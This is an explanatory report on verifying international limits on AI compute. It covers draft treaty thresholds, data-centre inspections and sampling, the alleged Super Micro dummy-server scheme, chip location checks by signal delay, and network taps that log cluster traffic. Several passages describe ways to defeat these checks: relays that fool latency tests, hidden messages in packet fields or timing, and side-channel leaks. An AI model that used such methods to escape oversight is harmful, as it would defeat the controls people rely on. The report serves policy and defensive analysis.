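# Human monitors of AI compute: inspecting data centres, verifying limits and enforcing caps

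## What would be limited, and what does a monitor have to find out?

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through computing power, or compute. Developers need compute for training, which builds or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Most of this work happens on specialised chips in data centres. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how many of these chips anyone may hold, or how much calculation anyone may do on them, to slow the arrival of AI systems that people might be unable to control. None of these agreements is in force. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but developers who cross it face extra duties, not a ban.

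Every such limit needs people to monitor it. These monitors inspect, audit, review evidence or decide on suspected breaches for a body independent of the party they watch. What they would have to find out depends on what the rule limits, and the drafts differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Why the rules aim at chips

A limit on dangerous abilities would address the danger more directly than a limit on chips, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Testing the finished model is a partial answer at best, because tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures that nobody thought to test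 for, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Both groups therefore fall back on compute as a proxy, which gives a regulator a number to act on before the model exists.

The proxy works only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of hardware, as it has so far. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, the compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Hardware on that scale fills buildings and draws a great deal of power, so it is easier to watch than data or an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

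Chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A monitor can therefore start counting new chips at a handful of factories instead of tracking thousands of buyers. The main exception is China, where a separate domestic supply chain is emerging, as Scher and colleagues concede.

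### Three kinds of cap

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches. Utilisation is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

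Most of the drafts use Nvidia's H100 chip as a reference. Its peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40 percent utilisation it does 4 × 10^14. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand would need 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, just under three days. The total computation is the same in both cases, but sixteen chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a back room, while ten thousand draw about ten megawatts.

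These results depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues get two years instead of five for the sixteen chips because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10^15. A monitor who cannot see the number format has to assume the faster one. With utilisation set to 100 percent, the formula still gives a safe upper limit on what a site could have computed since its owner switched it on, based only on the number and type of chips.

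A rule can limit different parts of the formula. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes caps on hardware from caps on operations, and the draft treaties add caps on individual training runs.

A cap on chips limits how much computing equipment an actor may own or use. Barnett's example is a ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, which allows five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. A monitor checks it by taking inventory of the chips. But the cap doesn't restrict what the chips are used for, and an owner can make up for having few chips by running them longer.

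A cap can limit the FLOP used in a given period. Barnett suggests 10^21 FLOP a month as an illustration, with the budget renewed each month or after an audit. By the arithmetic above, that is roughly what one H100 does in a month of continuous work. The monitor has to measure the computation used, either from a cloud provider's accounts or with a meter on the chip itself. Counting chips would not show whether a company complied, because even a company with a thousand chips would be within the cap if they were idle.

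A cap on FLOP in one training run most directly addresses what the drafters fear, a single very capable model. It is also the hardest of these caps to check, because someone has to decide what counts as one run. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into many small ones, each under the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore defines a run broadly, to include initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings. A monitor applying this definition needs to know which computations contributed to which model, and can't learn that from a chip count or a meter.

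This is why a draft may pair a cap on runs with a limit on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside the system. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one H100.) On their assumptions, such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. The owner could still break the cap on runs, but slowly enough that monitors can concentrate on larger clusters. For small owners, at least, monitors then have to check how many chips they have rather than how they use them.

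### Where the drafts draw the line

Four draft agreements give numbers. Two are described above, and the others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre's essay against building human-level general AI. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The figures in brackets convert speeds into the equivalent number of H100 chips running at peak speed.

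| Draft | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP in a training run; 10^23 FLOP in further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^22 FLOP in a training run; 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP in a training run | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP in a training run; 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP in a training run; 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
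| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in a training run; 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP in a training run; 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is stricter than their paper. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals. A developer that crossed this ceiling would face closer scrutiny.

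The compute threshold for the loosest ban is a thousand times that for the strictest. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Many of those models are public and can't be recalled, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications to them, so Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower limit on further training.

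The drafts also differ in how well their speed limits would prevent very large training runs. At 40 percent utilisation, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit needs about eight years to reach their banned total of 10^27 FLOP. Their speed limit would stop nearly everyone from reaching that total, so a monitor could enforce most of the ban by measuring clusters. Aguirre's largest permitted cluster would reach the same total in under ten months, so his monitors would have to track training runs.

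None of these numbers can stay fixed for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it falls by a factor of about three each year, and both Barnett and the draft treaty rely on that estimate. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below even Scher and colleagues' threshold for monitoring, and sixteen H100s would finish it in a week. Their draft treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the governing council has to agree if the change is to last beyond thirty days. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the ceiling whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

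Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need compute for experiments. He catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and of DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. His estimates leave out failed experiments, so the true figures were higher, but researchers under a cap would also use compute more sparingly. He also found that the compute behind new ideas was rising about two and a half times a year, so a cap might slow progress more later on. Still, his conclusion seems right on this evidence, and it means that a treaty would have to restrict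 research as well, or its monitors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

### What a monitor has to establish

The monitor's problem has the same parts whatever the numerical limit. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it by where the chips are, building on the structure of Scher and colleagues' draft.

Monitors have to show that the chips at declared sites are not used for anything forbidden. A declared site is a data centre that its owner has reported to the monitoring body and opened to checks, so the monitors know where it is and what it contains.

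*New chips reach declared sites.* Checking this is closer to bookkeeping. Monitors track each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and transport until someone installs it at a site they already monitor.

Monitors need evidence that no undeclared site has enough computing capacity to matter. Some chips were sold before the agreement began, and their owners may not report them.

The size of the cluster a monitor has to find depends on the draft. Scher and colleagues' definition covers clusters with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips, so an owner must declare three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Chips in different places also count as a cluster if they exceed the same total and either are joined by fast network links or work on a task together. Aguirre's licensing threshold is about sixty times higher.

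These tasks depend on one another. If monitors account for every new chip, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start, because secret sites can no longer restock and AI chips typically last a few years. But if that search misses a large site, even thorough inspections of the declared sites will cover only what the owners chose to disclose.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds fall. Monitors can still check each declared chip, and the factories remain few, but a small enough data centre looks like any other building. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not commercial secrecy, national sovereignty or how the United States and China would each satisfy themselves that the other was policing its own companies honestly. Any of these could make monitoring fail well before technical limits do.

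### Plan A: checking limits when AI can do the experts' work

Most of these drafts are set in a world much like the present one. *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, gives the fullest account of a different world. The AI Futures Project, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its main branch, called Plan A, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

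The deal assumes that each side will cheat if it can. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the project thinks they could find 98.5 percent. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors may inspect the other's sites. Companies go on training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Each government regulates its own firms while the others verify, and there is no world regulator. The scenario also includes public logs of AI research, tradable permits for compute, and arrangements to destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses.

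In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling. AI is by then at the "top-expert-dominating" level, about as good as the best human in practically every profession, but cheaper and faster. They hold it there for years while very large numbers of these systems work on how to make more powerful ones safe. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared the result to an artificial population that doubles once or twice a year as factories turn out chips and robots. Only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. The plan still keeps people in the monitoring. Auditors go to the other side's sites, and AI systems that watch other AI systems pass anything suspicious up to human monitors. This cannot be because the machines lack expertise, since the scenario assumes they have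 it.

Plan A's authors put the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo adds that even if it does, there is a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The 8 percent figure therefore describes a scenario that its own authors think unlikely, and it is useful here as a hard test of human monitoring, not as a labour-market forecast. The plan's timetable also depends on how long the checks can remain effective. Astral Codex Ten gives the project's estimate that a secret programme on the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Over a few decades, better chips and algorithms might let someone train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware, and inspectors could then no longer rule this out by counting data centres.

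Scher and colleagues want a halt instead, for decades if necessary. Their proposed treaty has a governing council that begins with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body runs the checks. Owners must move every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Existing models may keep running. A new training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Larger runs are forbidden unless the technical body grants an exception for a purpose such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

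Under the halt, monitors at a data centre would mainly have to find out whether anyone there is training a new model. Scher and colleagues think that is much easier than finding out whether an existing model is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they saw little need to check for the latter, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. Plan A's monitors would have to check inference too, because a data centre full of top-expert systems could do forbidden research without training anything. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reply on the project's behalf called a full shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. But a halt would have to cover research as well as chips, because algorithms could go on improving under a cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards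 superintelligence. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and monitors would have to keep track of those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

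## How do inspectors confirm where the chips are?

Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both require owners to move their AI chips into declared sites. Before inspectors check what the chips are computing, they have to confirm that the building holds every chip on the owner's list and no others. No treaty body does this yet. The nearest existing practice is American export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Commerce officials sometimes visit buyers in other countries to check whether the chips are still there.

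Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an inspection visit should go and what might replace it. They write for BIS but expect the same methods to help with a future international agreement. Monitors of a compute cap, however, have to look for undeclared chips as well as the missing ones that export officials look for.

### A visit, step by step

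Before a visit, the owner sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, the shipping and receiving records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet them. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading, matching licences, invoices, waybills and warehouse logs against one another. The inspectors then decide what they need to see. The inventory is the weak point, because BIS's records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many are on site today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A treaty would have to require these logs, or its inspectors would have little to check against.

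At the site, inspectors compare the building with its plans. Even without an inventory, they can notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds. By Taiwanese prosecutors' account, this check would have helped in September 2025, when staff from Nvidia and the American server maker Super Micro visited a data centre where a customer was supposed to install 130 AI servers. The prosecutors allege that the customer had passed off a price quote as its lease, and that an Nvidia manager hid from the visitors that the rented space could not meet the needs of 130 servers, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. One of the eight people charged, a project manager at the company that owned the space, denies the offence.

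Avellar and Grunewald's procedure has no step for finding rooms that the floor plan leaves out, presumably because it looks for smuggling, in which chips leave a data centre. Monitors enforcing a cap would need one, since an owner could hide extra chips in such a room. A laser scanner can measure the rooms, and software can compare them with the outside walls and flag any gap. A human inspector then has to notice if the guide keeps steering the party away from a locked door, and insist that the owner open it. Inspectors could also look for the power that hidden chips use, about a megawatt for a thousand H100s, by comparing the building's incoming supply with what the declared racks use.

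Software can easily count the racks from photographs. Multiplying that count by the servers in each rack and the chips in each server gives the site's capacity. Somebody still has to open the cabinets, because a full rack and an empty one can look alike with the door shut.

Next, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of machines. They should draw the sample themselves, on the spot, because an owner who knows in advance which machines they will open only needs to put those in order. They can use a phone to pick the random numbers and read the labels. They also look for signs that someone has peeled a label off and stuck it back on.

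A genuine label proves little about what is inside the box, so inspectors also test that the machine runs. Each advanced AI chip holds its own secret cryptographic key. When an inspector sends it a new challenge, the chip can use the key to sign a reply that no other chip could produce. This is called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as a slower but stronger confirmation. The chip and a laptop do the calculation, but the inspector must first unplug the machine from the outside network to make sure that the reply comes from it and not from a chip in another country.

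These checks describe the building on one day, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal on a cabinet shows that someone has opened it, but doesn't stop them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues by analogy with the checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the goal for AI hardware should be to make tampering evident, rather than absolutely impossible. The IAEA already leaves cameras in tamper-indicating housings at nuclear sites, and AI could watch such footage continuously.

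But data centres have legitimate reasons to break seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, that rate would mean 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. Each time, a monitor has to find out whether a technician removed a faulty chip or a good one.

The visit ends with a report that lists the machines checked, the discrepancies, the owner's explanations and any follow-up the inspectors recommend, with time-stamped photographs as evidence. A language model could draft the report, but the inspectors have to decide whether they believe the explanations, and they are accountable for that decision.

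### How many machines to check

Nobody can open every server at a large site, so the value of a visit depends on the sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the machines are dummies and that the inspectors check n machines at random. Each check picks a genuine machine with probability 1 − f, and all n do so with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one dummy is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

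If 1 percent of the machines are dummies, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. Site size hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the total, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 servers as for 10,000.

Small diversions are much harder to catch. At a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers, one percent is 125 servers, or a thousand chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would let nobody hold more than sixteen H100-equivalents outside declared sites, and sixteen H100s fill only two servers. If two dummies replaced those servers, inspectors would have to check about 9,700 servers, nearly four-fifths of the site, for a 95 percent chance of opening at least one dummy. (This figure is calculated without replacement because the formula breaks down for such a large sample.) Random sampling can therefore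 expose the diversion of a thousand chips but can't enforce a threshold of sixteen, for which monitors would have to attest every chip automatically or rely on seals.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who opens a dummy recognises it. If that happens only one time in ten, f falls in effect from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the same 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of catching a dummy. Getting back to 95 percent would take about 3,000 checks. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the checks as independent. If the inspector only reads labels and the dummies have convincing ones, more checks will not help.

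### The dummy servers

In March 2026 a court in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers on paper, but many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. To satisfy Super Micro's own compliance team, the men allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers.

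They allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the Department of Commerce. Sun and another broker unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. One defendant also posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment. A summary of the charges, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025 and includes allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have room for its purchases.

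Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw pleaded not guilty, with trial set for 2 November, and Chang was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware (*Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). In mid-November, Mint still described the allegations as not established in court (*What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

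If the allegations are true, nearly every machine was a dummy, so the inspectors could have exposed the fraud by switching on a single server. Reading more labels would not have helped. Servers boxed in a warehouse are awkward to switch on, which is one argument for counting chips as declared only once the owner has installed them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of everyone present with those the company sent in advance, examine the stickers for tampering, and physically test that the equipment works. Better inspection equipment wouldn't solve the problem of the "friendly" auditor, because a corrupt inspector can choose not to use it.

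### Checking without a visit

Visits are slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also rate several ways to check remotely. In their ratings, they assume methods that BIS or the industry could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Fixed cameras, viewed remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Relatively established |
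| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | New to export control |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive | New to export control |

Fixed cameras have long been used in arms control. The IAEA uses them, and the United Nations installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to carry a cryptographic certificate, so that the auditor knows which device the picture comes from, and to stand in view of another camera that would record any tampering. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while the auditor tells them which aisle to go to, which server to open and which code to hold up. The odd requests are meant to catch a recording or an AI-generated fake, since a forger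 has to invent a convincing response on the spot.

That protection will weaken as AI improves. A forger with good enough software could render the aisle, the server and the code in real time, and Plan A's data centres would be full of such software. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, as in nuclear safeguards, so that a forger would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once. The auditor would still see only the data sent from the owner's building.

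Return requests let staff inspect chips in person rather than on a screen. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip in the wrong country would probably arrive late or not at all. Staff could test the chips they receive at leisure, without a guide present. By the sampling formula, if a buyer has smuggled away half its chips, five requests have a 97 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has smuggled away 1 percent, even twenty requests have only an 18 percent chance. Return requests therefore suit large-scale diversion, such as that alleged in the Super Micro case. They require trained embassy staff and secure storage, so Avellar and Grunewald would begin in a few places with a high smuggling risk, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

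In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University judge signal-delay checks more robust than mailed-in chips or video. They recommend combining these checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. They also warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### Timing a signal

The method rests on the speed of light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signal makes the journey twice, so:

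greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the landmark. A slower reply does not show that the chip is far away, because network traffic may have delayed it. Officials can only "rule out that the chip is further away", Grunewald told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Satellite positioning would be more exact, but its signals are too weak inside a data centre. The signals are also easy to fake, for about $200 according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

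Real networks make the measurement less precise. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. If the verifier calculates with the speed of light in a vacuum, which no cheat can beat, honest chips will often reply too slowly to prove that they are nearby. Based on experiments with real network timings, IAPS estimated that honest chips would fail perhaps more than half the time. The verifier can accept slower replies, but then a cheat can pass off a more distant chip as nearby.

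A cheater could move the chip abroad and leave a relay at the approved site. The relay would forward each challenge over a private fibre line to the real chip, which would sign it correctly. Because the cryptographic signature is genuine, only the extra delay of about one millisecond for every 100 kilometres can expose the relay. Such lines aren't expensive. For a chip registered in Gdańsk, Poland, but actually about 100 kilometres away in Kaliningrad, Russia, Brass and Aarne estimate that the line would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The upper figure is about the price of four H100s.

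Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, proposed reducing the variation in reply times by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that the reply bypasses the owner's computer. In their simulations, honest replies over ordinary 5G took about 27 to 57 milliseconds, and a relay had to be 2,000 kilometres away before every relayed reply failed the test. With a low-latency version of 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off shrank to 2.6 milliseconds, and every reply relayed from 300 kilometres failed. However, they simulated only one device on an otherwise idle cell, and their design would only help with chips that haven't been built yet.

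This may be good enough for export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in, but a compute cap requires knowing which building. To tell a declared hall from a secret one five kilometres away, the verifier could allow no more than 50 microseconds of slack, about a fiftieth of what Rajaraman and colleagues achieved. Moving the landmark next door does not help unless reply times also vary less. China could therefore use a delay check to confirm that an American chip is somewhere near Dallas, but it would still need inspectors or seals to show that the chip is in the right data centre.

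The landmark servers need guarding too. To locate chips in China precisely, the other side would need servers nearby, where the Chinese government could tamper with them. The method also works only on chips that are running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't follow a chip through shipping or storage. If a chip stops responding, it may have been stolen, broken or switched off, and someone has to go and check.

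Estimates of how soon delay checks could be ready vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts them two to four years away and rates their precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald think they are possible within about a year and say a rudimentary version already works on H100s. They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

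### What American law may soon require

The US Congress is close to making location checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have reached a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text gives the department up to a year and a choice of methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be random, and that an owner who expects the auditors can move the evidence first. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, because staging a warehouse takes time.

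Nvidia's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

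On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which removed the last objection among the congressional leaders whose consent it needed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the text had changed little. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

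A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. When Nvidia offered such software only as an option, Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that the operator runs it and can disable or remove it.

The Act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States. Under Plan A, Chinese auditors would want the same assurance about the location of chips in Texas, which would have to come from a treaty.

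## How can anyone tell what the chips are being used for?

Monitors who know that a building holds 10,000 H100s still have to find out what the chips are computing. An inspector can't tell by looking whether a server is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The owner could prove what the chips are doing by giving monitors access to the code, the model and the customers' data, but a rival government would like to steal all of these. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check an owner's claims about how the chips are used without reading most of the underlying records.

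Yonadav Shavit laid out the basic scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional fingerprints of the model they were training, the owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would later test whether the recorded training could have produced those fingerprints.

Monitors have to check that an owner's declared work took place as described and kept to the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to do this: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. It adds three that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. In principle each could be enough on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. For now, though, Baker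 and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones.

### Subtracting the logged work

The check for undeclared work is a subtraction, known as compute accounting:

unexplained FLOP = FLOP the site could have done − FLOP in the owner's logs

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s each doing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 30 days (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) can do about 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP. If the logs cover 90 percent of that, 10^24 FLOP is missing, enough for the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow. The logs would have to cover 99.9 percent to bring the gap down to 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval.

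Nobody can estimate a site's capacity that precisely. If the chips ran at 45 percent utilisation, they did another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the whole hidden run in the example. Monitors could assume 100 percent to be safe, but then an honest owner would have to explain a gap of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP every month. An owner can also falsely claim that the declared jobs ran slowly and use the time saved for something else. Monitors would need their own estimate of how fast a given job should run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

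A gap between the chips' capacity and their logged use does not prove that anyone has cheated. Chips stand idle, jobs crash and engineers forget to log tests, so someone has to review the unlogged capacity with the owner. The comparison also depends on accurate logs, and an owner who wants to hide a training run may log it as something else.

### From the cable to the verdict

Monitors can test the logs by running a piece of recorded work again to see whether it gives the declared result (re-execution). For this they need a record that the owner can't rewrite. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposed a "digital perimeter" around a cluster, with a cryptographic commitment to all the traffic that crosses it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) works out this idea for existing data centres. It is a working draft from the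 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published partly to invite corrections from experts.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on a group of a few hundred chips. Data can enter or leave the group only through a cable with a network tap, a device that copies whatever passes. The tap cuts the traffic into blocks and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. Only the hashes leave the building, and the owner and the monitors receive identical copies of them. The owner keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each block contained.

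Both sides now hold hashes of a record that the owner can no longer change. Days or years later, the monitors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the traffic behind them. The traffic goes into an isolated facility on the same site, possibly no bigger than three racks. Computers there confirm that it matches the hashes, rebuild the customer's question and the model's answer, and run the model on the question again. If the answer is the same, the owner's account of that block of traffic is true. The computers then check that the work followed the rules, for instance that the model is on an approved list. Only a verdict leaves the facility, and if everything is in order, it may be just the list of hashes checked.

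The owner has to commit to its records before the monitors choose which blocks to check. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for those blocks alone.

Re-running everything would take a second data centre, but monitors can check a random sample instead, using the same arithmetic as for site inspections. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will expose the false reporting with 96 percent confidence. If each record stands for about the same amount of computing, 0.1 percent of the example site's computing in a month is 10^22 FLOP. A mislabelled run of 10^24 FLOP would take up a tenth of the records, so 30 checks would expose it with the same confidence.

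An owner could also leave the run out of the records altogether. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the tap does not stop chips from doing extra work. But the results are of little use until they leave the data centre, and the hashes cover everything that leaves by cable, so the owner would have to smuggle them out. Network messages contain fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, and a cheat could hide a message in those fields or in the exact timing of the traffic. The device Cankaya and colleagues propose rewrites the fields and evens out the timing before passing the traffic on.

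Data could also leak out by radio, sound or the power line. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jammers to limit this, and thinks it realistic to hold the leaks below kilobits per second, but not at zero. At a thousand bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to leak out, but a page of text describing a better training algorithm would take less than a minute. The defence therefore works much better against the theft of a forbidden model than against forbidden research.

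### Hardware that neither side trusts

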